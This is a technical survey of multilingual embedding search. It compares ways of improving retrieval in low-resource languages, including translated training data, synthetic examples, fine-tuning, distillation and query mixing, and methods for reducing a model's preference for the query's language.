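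Embedding models can fix most of this, but only after suitable training. XLM-R, which has had no search training, put the right document in its top hundred for 1.0% of queries, about the same as random selection from the collection of 9,055 documents. An embedding model from the company Nomic, trained for cross-lingual search, reached 82.6%.

After further training on CLIRMatrix, Nomic's model reached 96.2% for English–Spanish, 94.6% for English–Chinese and 79.6% for Arabic–Russian. The small gap between Spanish and Chinese suggests that a change of script is no longer a large obstacle when one language is English. Arabic–Russian may be harder because few training pairs connect the two directly. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the collection is so small that the top hundred results are more than 1% of it.

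### Script or amount of text?

*ALEE* found lower accuracy in languages where XLM-R's tokeniser splits the same content into more tokens. Spearman's correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.79 on the data set with 200 languages, −0.71 on the one with 275 and −0.52 on the one with 61. Eight of the 14 smaller models in the study use this tokeniser, so the counts are only a rough guide for the other six.

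The correlations are about as strong as those with the amount of pre-training text, but they do not establish a separate effect. Less text results in a poorer vocabulary, and so more tokens, and also gives the model less to learn from. Separating the two effects requires cases where either the script or the amount of text stays the same.

Romansh comes close to the first case. It has about 60,000 speakers, and its five regional written forms and shared standard, Rumantsch Grischun, all use Latin script. The table gives median token counts and accuracy averaged over the 14 models. Random guessing would score 0.50 on accuracy.

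| Written form | Speakers | Tokens per text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | official documents only | 58 | 0.746 |
| Vallader | 6,500 | 61 | 0.729 |
| Sursilvan | 18,000 | 59 | 0.724 |
| Puter | 5,500 | 58 | 0.717 |
| Surmiran | 3,000 | 64 | 0.712 |
| Sutsilvan | 1,000 | 65 | 0.700 |

The two smallest of the six Romansh forms have the most tokens and the lowest accuracy. Rumantsch Grischun, the standard form, has the highest accuracy although it is nobody's native dialect, perhaps because official use has put more of it online. *ALEE* reports a correlation of −0.986 between tokens and accuracy, but the rounded counts in the table give only about −0.70. Puter, for instance, has as few tokens as Rumantsch Grischun but lower accuracy. Six closely related forms are also too few to establish a general rule. Most models scored 10% to 20% below their all-language average on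 Romansh, so the Latin script does not guarantee good results.

Ziegler and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same 701 sentences in each of five languages, then tested them on matching each test sentence with its translation among 204 candidates. With token input, the models ranked the right translation first for 27% of sentences when all five languages used Latin script, and for 14% when each used a different script. With byte input, the results were 45% and 15%.

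Language relatedness is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. The Latin-script group (English, Spanish, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili) spans four language families, while the other group (English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese) spans three. A shared script probably helped because names and loanwords looked alike. *Multilingual Embeddings*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, likewise concludes that transfer between languages depends largely on how models represent individual tokens.

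These small models had no pre-training, and the success of Nomic's model on English–Chinese suggests that enough of the right training makes up for most of the benefit of a shared script. Script therefore matters most for languages with little training data, which have the fewest other links to English. For search within one language, the amount of text and a tokeniser suited to the language probably matter more than the script.

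## Training data for search and attempts to close the gap

Developers fine-tune search models on queries paired with passages that answer them, and most of these pairs are in English. The best-known collection, Microsoft's MS MARCO, pairs questions that people typed into Bing with web passages that annotators marked as answers. It has 8.8 million passages.

Few organisations can build something similar in another language, because it takes either a popular search engine whose owner is willing to publish queries or a lot of paid work by native speakers. Even MIRACL, whose team hired native speakers, has no training questions in Yoruba.

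The Hugging Face post *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* (2026) compares two English embedding models that started from the same pre-trained model but were trained on different search data. Their average scores on a set of English search tests differ by almost 2.5 points out of 100. The team behind the post assembled 665 million English training pairs, filtered from 1.4 billion. They decided against doing the same in other languages, partly because of the expense and partly because they could not judge the quality of text in languages they do not speak natively.

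### How English training carries over

Training on English question-passage pairs can improve search in Amharic because a multilingual model uses the same parameters for both languages. For example, the model might learn from English pairs that a question with "when" matches a passage with a date. If pre-training has already given the Amharic word for "when", መቼ, a similar internal representation, the model can also match Amharic questions to passages with dates. If pre-training included too little Amharic for that, little of what the model learns from English carries over to Amharic.

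Training on English alone helps search in many languages but leaves much room for improvement. mContriever, for example, scored far higher on Mr. TyDi after fine-tuning on native questions than after fine-tuning on English ones.

### Translating the training set

Developers can get more training pairs by translating the English ones. mMARCO is a machine translation of MS MARCO into 13 languages, so it covers 14 including English. Because each question and passage keeps its identifier, developers can also pair a question in one language with a passage that answers it in another.

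mMARCO's translations are usable but not clean. *When Does Mixing Help?* (Zhu, Huang and Kan, 2026) found Latin letters in more than half of the Chinese passages. In a sample of these passages, most of the Latin text was names and abbreviations, but 12% contained ordinary English words and 10% had garbled characters. mMARCO also has no languages from the lowest three levels of a six-level scale of language resources, so Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba are missing.

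The mDenseOn team translated their English query-document pairs into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Swedish, Norwegian and Arabic. A 24-billion-parameter language model translated each query together with its document so that both used the same terms. The collection has about 2.8 billion pairs, including the English originals and 220 million cross-language pairs. For the final training stage, the team added smaller sets, including native questions from MIRACL.

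They trained two models on this data. mDenseOn stores one vector per text, and mLateOn stores one per token. The table gives average nDCG@10 on MIRACL, multiplied by 100, for the five MIRACL languages with search training data and for the 13 without. BGE-M3, which is about twice as large and trained on many more languages, is included for comparison. Its score for the 13 languages is calculated from its two published averages.

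| Model | 5 languages in the search training | 13 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| mDenseOn | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| mLateOn | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 62.2 | 72.5 |

The two columns are not comparable because four of the five trained languages are English, German, French and Spanish, where most models score low on MIRACL. Comparing models within a column is safer. mDenseOn is 2.6 points behind BGE-M3 in the trained languages and 15 points behind in the others. In Swahili it scores 42.3, while the older multilingual-e5-base scores 71.1. Translating English pairs into eight languages, seven of them European, evidently did little for Swahili search with a single-vector model.

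mLateOn transfers much better. It is ahead of BGE-M3 in the trained languages and 5 points behind in the others, and it scores 69.1 in Yoruba. The team suggest that squeezing a whole text into one vector loses some of the links between languages that pre-training created, though they did not test this directly. One vector per token takes more storage, so better transfer has a running cost.

mDenseOn scored 56.7 on the English tests, slightly above the 56.2 of the team's earlier English-only model, which is half the size. The team did not have people check the translations, and they warn that translated queries and documents may share more words than real ones do.

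### Synthetic examples

A language model can also write training examples from scratch. In *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages*, Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026) started with ordinary sentences in the target language, called anchors. For each anchor, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote a positive, a sentence that follows from the anchor, and a hard negative, a similar-looking sentence that contradicts it. For "The air in the chemistry laboratory is deadly", a good positive is "The air in the chemistry lab will kill you" and a good hard negative is "The chemistry lab is a very safe place". Each language had 275,000 training examples.

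The researchers tried three ways of producing the examples:

- Prompting gives Gemma a few English examples and asks for output in the target language.
- Adapter composition uses small sets of extra weights, called adapters, that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. An adapter trained to write English examples is added to λ · (target-language adapter − English adapter), where λ sets the strength of the language change.
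- XL-LoRA, a method the researchers devised, keeps the anchor in the target language but has Gemma write the positive and negative in English, the language it writes best.

They compared these with fine-tuning only on human-annotated English examples. The embedding models are built on XLM-R and on mmBERT, a newer multilingual model. The scores are Spearman correlations with human judgments of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100.

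| Training examples | Average of 7 languages, XLM-R | Average of 7 languages, mmBERT | Hausa, mmBERT | Korean, mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 66.8 | 29.4 | 79.6 |
| Prompting | 68.4 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 68.0 |
| Adapter composition | 70.9 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| XL-LoRA | 72.3 | 72.3 | 56.1 | 72.6 |

Synthetic examples nearly doubled the score in Hausa, where weak transfer from English left more room for improvement. In Korean, however, human-written English examples worked better than any synthetic ones. On search tests, adapter composition and XL-LoRA also placed more of the relevant documents in the top ten than English-only training did, while prompting placed fewer there.

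Prompting Gemma produced obviously flawed training data. Its Turkish sentences contained stray German, Russian and Chinese words, and many of its negatives just added "not" to the anchor. An embedding model can learn to spot the extra word without learning much about meaning.

XL-LoRA needs no labelled data in the target language, but Gemma's adapter still has to learn the task from about 10,000 examples in other languages. These must be good human translations. When Basoz and colleagues used machine translations, the positive example Gemma produced for the chemistry sentence was "The air in the laboratory was lethally silent".

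### Fine-tuning on text in the language

News headlines paired with their articles can substitute for search data. Omotoso, Shopeju and colleagues (2025), in *Improving BGE-M3 Multilingual Dense Embeddings for Nigerian Low Resource Languages*, collected about 33,000 such pairs in Yoruba, 18,000 in Igbo and 85,000 in Hausa, mostly from news sites. They also used Gemma to translate 45,000 of the headlines into English, to train the model to find Nigerian-language articles from English queries. Training an early version took only six hours on one graphics processor.

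Each training step used one query, its article and one unrelated article. The team held out the test queries from Wura, a collection of Nigerian-language texts. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | BGE-M3 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wura, Yoruba | 0.785 | 0.920 |
| Wura, Igbo | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Wura, Hausa | 0.858 | 0.923 |
| Wura, English queries | 0.738 | 0.862 |
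| MIRACL, Yoruba | 0.595 | 0.600 |

The gains on Wura are large, but there is almost no gain on MIRACL's 119 Yoruba questions. The increase there is 0.004, and one relevant passage moving from second place to first would produce the same increase.

The model probably learned to match headlines with articles more than it learned Yoruba. Another experiment by Omotoso and colleagues supports this. Fine-tuning BGE-M3 on the Yoruba data alone raised its scores from 0.850 to 0.905 in Igbo and from 0.882 to 0.912 in Hausa. Adding Igbo data raised the Igbo score to 0.933, so about two thirds of the total gain in Igbo had come from Yoruba examples. Some of that gain could be real transfer between Nigerian languages, but Hausa also improved, and it is unrelated to Yoruba. The same uncertainty affects the Amharic fine-tuning results.

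Fine-tuning on one language after another also caused some forgetting. The Yoruba score fell from 0.937 to 0.930 after training on Igbo and to 0.912 after Hausa, so the team trained on all the languages together.

Fine-tuning had a more serious side effect on BGE-M3's other search method, which uses a weight for each word, somewhat like BM25, instead of vectors. The team trained only the vectors, and the score for searching by word weights fell from 0.671 to 0.046 in Yoruba and from 0.727 to 0.076 in Igbo. Many search systems combine the two methods, and their results could get worse after this fine-tuning.

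### Copying a strong English model

Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the output of a stronger teacher model. *MIMO* (Jang, Hong and Lim, 2026) uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the teacher and gives it only English text. The student receives the same text in another language and learns to produce the teacher's vector.

In the first stage, the student trains on sentences that have English translations, up to 500,000 per language. For a sentence x and its English translation e, the loss is:

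1 − cos( ψ(student(x)), teacher(e) )

The function ψ converts the student's vector to the length of the teacher's. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

To search well, the student must match sentences and also tell the right passage from similar wrong ones. The second stage therefore uses questions and passages from mMARCO and adds a contrastive loss, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for distillation. Jang and colleagues compared the result with ordinary contrastive training on the same data. The table gives nDCG@10 on MIRACL, multiplied by 100, for two students.

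| Language | XLM-R large, contrastive | XLM-R large, MIMO | mmBERT, contrastive | mmBERT, MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 42.7 | 35.7 | 40.8 |
| German | 33.8 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 40.3 |
| Indonesian | 37.9 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| Hindi | 36.9 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 31.8 |
| Arabic | 51.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 43.7 |
| Average of 10 languages | 38.3 | 44.2 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Distillation raised both averages but did not narrow the gaps. With XLM-R, English gained 7 points and German 10, while Arabic and Indonesian each gained less than 2. With mmBERT, Arabic and Hindi scores fell. They also fell when the team trained mmBERT on mixed-language pairs without a teacher, so those pairs are a likelier cause of the drop than distillation.

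Both students score far below multilingual-e5-base, which reached 51.2 in English and 71.6 in Arabic on MIRACL. So distillation on mMARCO improves a weak training method but does not replace broader training data. Its gains are larger in mixed-language search, mostly on tests made of parallel translations.

All of MIMO's training languages come from mMARCO, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that needing translated pairs could be an obstacle for languages without good translation.

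### Amharic and Khmer

Wu, Ren and Verberne (2024), in *What are the limits of cross-lingual dense passage retrieval for low-resource languages?*, tried to teach Amharic and Khmer to mDPR, an older search model built on mBERT. mBERT's pre-training included neither language. Its vocabulary lacks their scripts, so it replaced many words with the same "unknown" token.

The team first added 37,852 Amharic and 22,164 Khmer tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model to predict masked words. Next, they joined each sentence to its translation and masked words in both, so the model could use one language to fill gaps in the other. Finally, they fine-tuned it for search on passages in the partner language and 5,000 training questions machine-translated into Amharic or Khmer.

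Each language was tried with three partners. Amharic was paired with English, Thai and Arabic, a distant relative of Amharic. Khmer was paired with English, Arabic and Thai, which shares much of Khmer's vocabulary.

Aligning the languages improved search only modestly, and scores stayed low. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model, the data and the evaluation would all have to improve.

A filter for similarity in meaning kept only 149,573 of the 346,517 Amharic–English sentence pairs collected from the web, and only 119,757 of the 412,381 Khmer–English pairs. The filter relied on machine translation into English, so it may have thrown out some good pairs as well.

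### Training on 200 languages at once

Developers can train a model on as many languages as possible from the start, instead of adapting it to one language at a time. *ML-Embed* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models with 140 million to 8 billion parameters. Their training data, which first appeared in *F2LLM-v2* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), consists of 60 million public samples in more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on languages that earlier models served badly. That is about a fiftieth of the 2.8 billion pairs used to train mDenseOn, spread over more than 20 times as many languages.

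CodeFuse AI trained *ML-Embed-0.6B* first on a large set of search examples and then on a mixture of tasks in many languages, according to the model card. It also trained the models to work when cut down. A user can run only the first 16 of the 28 layers, for example, or keep only the first few hundred of the 1,024 numbers in each vector. Some versions are small enough to run on a phone.

ML-Embed set records on 9 of the 17 benchmarks its developers tried, which together contain 430 tasks, and they report particularly strong results in low-resource languages. But a benchmark score is an average and can hide a drop in one language, as it did for Yoruba with NVIDIA's visual models. According to the model card, performance may vary by language. Cutting a model down may also hurt performance in some languages more than others, as it did for Assamese in the smaller E5 models, so a cut-down ML-Embed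 needs its own test in each language.

### Translating the query or the documents

Software can also translate at search time, with no change to the model. It can translate the Amharic question about Adwa into English, then search English documents with the translation.

Zhu and colleagues compared queries in two languages on the same documents, using BGE-M3 and mMARCO. In all 70 cases where the documents were in one language, the query in that language performed better than its equivalent in the other. Translating the query into the documents' language should therefore help if the translation is good.

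The comparison makes translation look better than it would in real use, because mMARCO's English questions are the human originals and the other versions are translations of them. Someone who searches in Amharic starts with a good Amharic question, and the errors are in the English translation. A system that mistranslates the name Adwa will search for the wrong thing, however good its embedding model is.

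Translating the documents avoids a delay at search time, and a whole passage gives the translator more context than a short question. But every document has to be translated in advance, which takes little compute for MIRACL's small Yoruba collection and a lot for tens of millions of passages. The best Yoruba score reported on MIRACL came from translating the text into English, which is good evidence for this method because people wrote the questions and passages in Yoruba.

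### Mixing a query with its translation

A system can also search with the original query and its translation at once. Zhu and colleagues embedded both and took a weighted average of the two vectors:

e = (1 − w) · e_English + w · e_Amharic

They then scaled the result to length 1. The weight w is the Amharic share, and no retraining is necessary.

Averaging can beat both queries if they make different mistakes. Suppose a search has one right passage and two wrong ones, with these similarities to each query:

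| Passage | Amharic query | English query | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Wrong, about another battle | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Wrong, about another year | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Each query alone ranks a wrong passage first, but the average ranks the right one first. Scaling the vector multiplies all three scores by the same number, so the order stays the same.

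In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested 35 pairs of languages from mMARCO. The best mixture beat the better single-language query in 88 of 105 cases, but by only 0.70 points of nDCG@10 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. For documents in languages other than English, English was always the most useful language to mix in.

The team then added five languages with fewer resources and found much larger gains:

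| Language | Gain with documents in that language | Best share of English | Gain with documents in that language and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 7.04 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Sinhala | 4.60 | 50% | −0.03 |
| Swahili | 4.32 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Nepali | 2.86 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Khmer | 2.82 | 50% | −0.18 |

The average gain is 4.33 points, but only when the collection has no English documents. When it has some, a purely English query works about as well.

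In this test, one model translated 100,000 English passages into each language and another translated the questions, so the Amharic query is a machine translation of the English original. Mixing in the English query may partly restore what the translation lost. If an Amharic speaker wrote the question, the translation errors would be in the English version instead, so mixing in English could help much less.

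Leftover English words in the Arabic text also inflate the gains. When the researchers removed every Arabic question and passage containing Latin letters, the gain from mixing English into Arabic queries fell from 2.92 points to 1.13. Better models also benefit less. On Arabic documents, mixing added 7.4 points for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model and 1.2 for the largest. The best weight for a language pair is easy to find, though. In a test on mMARCO's languages, weights chosen on one set of queries gained 0.72 points on another set, out of a possible 0.76.

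### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Text or people in the language | Translation | Computing | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated training set | none | millions of pairs | very high | written by native speakers |
| Synthetic examples (XL-LoRA) | 275,000 ordinary sentences | human translations in other languages | a large language model writes the examples | sentence-similarity and search tests |
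| Fine-tuning on headlines | tens of thousands of articles | optional | hours on one graphics processor | news and Wikipedia in the language |
| Distillation | sentences with English translations | the search data too | a large teacher model | written by native speakers (MIRACL); mostly translated (mixed-language search) |
| Training on 200 languages | public data in each language | not essential | high | 430 tasks of many kinds |
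| Document translation | none | every document | grows with the collection | written by native speakers (Yoruba) |
| Query mixing | none | every query | very low | machine-translated |

Most of these methods depend on a translator or language model that works well in the language. Developers can choose among several for Swahili or Hindi. For a language with hardly any text, such as Oromo, the shortage that weakens search is likely to weaken translators and language models too, so several of these methods may fail together.

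Headlines are the easiest alternative to collect where a language has news sites, but the Yoruba result on MIRACL suggests that training on them does little for people who search by asking questions. Native speakers can write training questions instead. MIRACL took 10,000 hours for 78,000 questions, or roughly eight minutes each, including judging the passages, although some of the questions came from an older dataset. At that rate, 5,000 training questions in Yoruba would take about 640 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person.

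## Why mixed-language results favour some languages

Better training data improves search within a language, but a model that handles Amharic well can still favour some languages when it ranks Amharic passages against passages in other languages.

### How a vector carries language

During pre-training, a model has to predict an Amharic word to fill a gap in an Amharic sentence, so its internal vectors must encode the language of the text as well as its meaning. Search training does little to remove the language information, because most training pairs match a question with a passage in the same language.

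Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, measured the effect in vectors taken from Llama 2, a language model not trained for search. They compared sentences in 18 languages with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the same language. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence was closer to the original than the translation was. The figure is probably lower for models trained for search.

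The language part of a vector can move a less relevant passage up the ranking, as in Bafna and colleagues' construction. Suppose each vector has three numbers, two for meaning and one for language, and English and Chinese texts have opposite values for language. Someone asks the Adwa question in English.

| Text | Meaning | Language | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| English query | 1, 0 | 0.5 | |
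| Chinese passage with the answer | 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.60 |
| English passage about another battle | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The Chinese passage matches the query's meaning exactly, but the wrong English passage ranks above it because its language matches.

This mechanism favours documents in the query's language, whatever that is. English documents can also rank too high for queries in other languages. A likely reason is that English dominates the training data and is usually one of the two languages in cross-language training pairs.

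### Chinese queries on a balanced collection

*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for the query's language on Belebele. The test combined Belebele's 488 passages, each in ten languages, into one collection of 4,880, so every language had the same content. All ten versions of the right passage counted as relevant, so a perfect top 20 had ten relevant passages and ten irrelevant ones.

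The team searched this collection with 900 Chinese queries, using the embedding model multilingual-e5-large. On average, the top 20 results included only 2.6 relevant passages, along with 16.96 wrong passages in Chinese and 0.39 in the other nine languages combined. Without a language preference, Chinese would have supplied about a tenth of the wrong passages, or 1.7. English supplied only 0.001, so the model was favouring the query's language rather than English.

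Chinese has plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of text does not explain this result. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the same model on a similar Belebele collection with 14 languages. Its nDCG@20 was 0.816 with English queries and 0.321 with Chinese ones, although the questions and passages were the same.

An overall score can hide a preference for the query's language if many relevant documents are in that language. Jang and colleagues report a separate score, Target-Languages Recall@20, which is the share of relevant documents in other languages that reach the top 20. For English queries, multilingual-e5-large found 30.2% of all relevant European Parliament speeches but only 9.5% of the relevant speeches in other languages.

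### Subtracting a language vector

SHIFT corrects the document vectors before anyone searches. It needs pairs of passages with the same meaning, one in the query's language (the source) and one in language ℓ. For each language, it averages the difference between the two vectors over N pairs:

V_ℓ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( zᵢ^ℓ − zᵢ^source )

The two passages in a pair mean the same thing, so the meaning parts roughly cancel and the average mostly reflects language. The system then subtracts a share α of this vector from every document in language ℓ:

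z′ = z − α · V_ℓ

In the example above, V for Chinese is (0, 0, −1). With α at 0.6, the Chinese passage becomes (1, 0, 0.1), and its similarity to the query rises from 0.60 to 0.93. The passage now ranks well above the wrong English one.

Jang and colleagues estimated the vectors from 533,000 mMARCO passages and tested six embedding models. The table gives nDCG@20 for four of them, first as an average over four test collections with English queries, then for Chinese queries on Belebele.

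| Model | English queries, before | English queries, after | Chinese queries, before | Chinese queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.321 | 0.825 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Llama Nemotron Embed 1B | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.661 |
| GTE-Qwen2 1.5B | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.875 | 0.884 |

The gains are very large for multilingual-e5-large and tiny for BGE-M3, which had little language preference to correct. An older method, which subtracts each language's average vector from both queries and documents, also helped multilingual-e5-large. But it lowered BGE-M3's English average from 0.715 to 0.703, perhaps because it also removed some meaning.

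The researchers chose α for each model on the same collections they report results for, which may overstate the gains a little. They used 0.6 for multilingual-e5-large and 1.0 for the others, but every value from 0.1 to 1.0 improved the average score.

Most of these collections are translations. On native Chinese and Russian news from NeuCLIR, with English queries, SHIFT raised multilingual-e5-large's score from 0.409 to 0.448, but the average gain across all six models was only 0.011. The test excluded Persian because mMARCO does not cover it.

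The method needs translated text in each language and a language label for each document. When Jang and colleagues used software to guess the labels on the NeuCLIR news, it was right for only 50.2% of documents, and the score rose to 0.421 instead of the 0.448 reached with correct labels. The vectors must also be re-estimated for each embedding model and query language. A system with searchers in many languages can move both queries and documents towards English, which avoids keeping a separate index for each language. This raised the average score for multilingual-e5-large from 0.521 to 0.696 on queries in many languages.

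The published vectors cover only mMARCO's languages, but estimating an average takes much less data than training a model. A few thousand translated passages might be enough.

### Editing out language features

Kim and colleagues' method, LANGSAE, does not need translations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Here the vector e has 1,024 numbers and the list has 262,144 features, of which at most 4,096 are active for any text:

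f = TopK( ReLU( Encoder(e) ) )

e ≈ Decoder(f)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the 4,096 largest. The team trained the autoencoder on about 96 million pieces of text in ten languages.

To find the language features, the team computed the share of texts in each language for which each feature is active. A feature that is active in at least 99.9% of Chinese texts can hardly depend on what a text is about, so it probably reflects the language or the script. For each Chinese query or document, the system sets these features to zero, along with any that pass the threshold in several languages. It then rebuilds the vector and scales it to length 1.

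On Belebele, this raised the average nDCG@20 of multilingual-e5-large from 0.536 to 0.653. Chinese queries gained most, from 0.340 to 0.695, while English queries rose from 0.732 to 0.764. The average top 20 for a Chinese query now had 6.8 relevant passages instead of 2.6, and 5.3 wrong Chinese passages instead of 17. Those 5.3 are still about four times as many as there would be if wrong passages were split evenly across languages.

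Rebuilding the vectors without removing any features gave 0.541, so nearly all the gain came from the removal. With a different model, jina-embeddings-v3, the whole procedure raised the Belebele average only from 0.540 to 0.543. As with SHIFT, the benefit depends on how strong the model's initial preference was.

Scores for Russian queries barely changed on Belebele, from 0.274 to 0.277. Both embedding models did badly on these queries but scored above 0.75 in Russian on XQuAD, another set of translated passages, so the Russian part of the Belebele test may be faulty.

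Editing a stored vector takes about a twentieth of the computing time of embedding the text again, which makes LANGSAE practical for large existing collections. However, it needs a language label for each text, and its results are sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the Belebele score to 0.482, worse than with no editing, and at 99.5% the score fell to 0.087.

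This sensitivity could be a problem for low-resource languages. Distinguishing a feature active in 99.9% of texts from one active in 99.7% takes thousands of texts. Kim and colleagues had about 2.4 million texts per language for this step, and none of their ten languages had as little text as Yoruba.

### Rerankers

Cross-encoder rerankers do not use these vectors, so they can bring language preference back after the first search.

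Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Languages Matter* with 2,700 MKQA questions in 13 languages. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages from Wikipedias in all 13, and a reranker chose the best five. In the paper's detailed analysis, around 60% of the passages chosen by the BGE reranker were in English or the query's language. The introduction gives a higher figure of more than 70%.

Some of that share is to be expected, because English Wikipedia is by far the largest and MKQA's questions were first asked in English, so English passages probably do answer more of them. To estimate what a neutral system would choose, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, reranked each group separately and had a language model answer the question from each group's top five. The languages that led to the best answer were spread much more evenly than the reranker's choices.

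The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because languages that led to equally good answers shared the credit equally. If a question is easy, or the language model can answer it without the passages, nearly every language ties and the estimate looks even, however few of the passages are useful.

The researchers also retrained the rerankers on passages that had helped language models answer correctly, whatever language the passages were in. This brought the BGE reranker's choices much closer to the estimated distribution and raised its score on PEER, a measure of language fairness. Its nDCG@5 on held-out questions rose from 0.467 to 0.553. A second reranker, from the Qwen3 family, also ranked better, but its mix of languages changed little. Generated answers improved by only one or two points out of 100. Training on a similar number of mMARCO queries did not improve the answers, so more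 multilingual data is not enough by itself.

### Faults deeper inside the model

SHIFT and LANGSAE both treat language as removable from a vector after it has been computed. But a study of models that match images with captions found a gap between languages that this kind of removal did not fix.

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested two such models, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on 1,000 images with captions in 11 languages. Five of these languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu) were low-resource, meaning they are rare in the image-caption data that developers collect from the web. MetaCLIP-2 ranked the right caption first (Recall@1) for an average of 78.1% of images in the six high-resource languages and 44.1% in the low-resource ones. For SigLIP-2, the averages were 63.3% and 21.7%.

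A simple classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector with more than 99% accuracy. Erasing the directions that made this possible reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. But MetaCLIP-2's average in the low-resource languages only fell from 44.1% to 43.0%, and SigLIP-2's from 21.7% to 21.6%.

The model processes a caption in a series of blocks. Three blocks before the end, the researchers replaced the internal vector that summarises a Swahili caption with the one from the same caption in English. MetaCLIP-2's Swahili score rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, about the same as its English score of 69.4%. When they instead used the vector from an unrelated English caption, the average for the low-resource languages fell to 7.7%. The gain therefore came from the caption's meaning, not simply from using an English vector.

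These results do not contradict SHIFT or LANGSAE, because each list in this study had captions in only one language. Subtracting the same vector V from every caption lowers each caption's dot product with an image q by the same amount, q · V, so the order hardly changes. In a mixed list, this amount differs by language, so the order can change a lot. A correction to the finished vectors can therefore reduce language preference but should do little for a language the model represents badly.

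Replacing internal vectors can locate the fault, but it is not a practical repair because it requires an English translation of every caption. Han and colleagues instead retrained the first four of MetaCLIP-2's 24 text blocks on translated captions. This raised the Swahili score to 42.1% and the low-resource average to 53.7% without lowering the high-resource average. They did not test text-only search models.

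Lin and colleagues also made their repair inside the model, removing language directions from several layers of Llama 2 so that later layers worked from the altered vectors. The average score across 208 tests, each within a single language, rose from 43.8 to 51.1 out of 100. This fits the idea that changes inside a model can improve results within a single language, although these vectors were not trained for search and the team did not test mixed-language ranking.

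### Weak representation and preference for English

A model can perform poorly in a language, favour English over it, or both. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tests for these two faults separately. It has 953 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as whether a man is feeding an elephant or a giraffe, with captions in 14 languages. Manea and colleagues ran 12 models on it.

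In one part of the test, both captions are in the same language and the model has to choose the right one for each image, which measures how well it handles that language. In another part, the right caption is in one language and the wrong one in another. A model that is simply bad at Azerbaijani should reject correct Azerbaijani captions at about the same rate whatever the language of the wrong caption, whereas a model that prefers English should choose wrong captions especially often when they are in English. The query is an image, so a preference for English cannot come from matching the query's language.

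On average, the 12 models ranked a wrong English caption above a correct Azerbaijani one more often than the reverse, by 24 cases per 100 examples. The difference was 15 for Slovak and 5 for Russian.

Google's Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English. When both captions were in the same language, it chose correctly for both images in 76.7% of pairs in English, 74.2% in Ukrainian and 73.3% in Greek. Because these scores are close, poor ability in Ukrainian or Greek is unlikely to be the main reason Gemma 3 disfavoured captions in those languages when the languages were mixed.

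SigLIP 2 Giant, another Google model, showed the opposite pattern. It was correct for 73.5% of pairs in English and only 48.2% in Azerbaijani. But Azerbaijani lost to English by 13 cases per 100 and to the other languages by about 12 on average, so English had almost no special advantage. This model needs better training in Azerbaijani, while Gemma 3 needs a correction for its preference. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had hardly any language preference, although it was also weaker in Azerbaijani than in English.

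Image captions are very different from search passages, and Manea and colleagues did not check whether the translated captions were equally difficult. The distinction still applies to text search. Either fault could give an Amharic passage a low position, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell which one did.

### When searchers want their own language

Preferring the query's language is not always a mistake. Kim and colleagues report results for a Chinese question about where the Amazon River's water comes from. Before editing, a Chinese passage about the Amazon came first, followed by Chinese passages about a dam, the Vikings, an ancient civilisation in India and UN peacekeepers in Haiti. After editing, the same passage still came first, followed by its Portuguese, English, French and Spanish versions.

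The edited list scores much higher, but a searcher who reads only Chinese finds the answer in first place in both lists, and the other four passages are translations of it. Tests made of parallel translations reward a system for returning the same content many times, so score gains on them overstate the improvement most searchers would notice. The difference is large for the publishers of the other versions, because their passages moved into the top five.

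A query's language is also a clue to what the searcher wants. A question in Finnish about unemployment benefit is probably about Finland, and a Finnish page is more likely to have the right rules. If two passages are equally good, most people would presumably choose the one they can read without translation.

The preference is harder to defend when it raises the ranking of passages that do not answer the question. The Yoruba Wikipedia could not answer the question about tennis courts, so a system with a strong preference for Yoruba would fill the top of a mixed list with unrelated Yoruba passages, even though a translated English or French page would have helped. In RAG, the language of the passages matters less, unless the user wants to check the sources.

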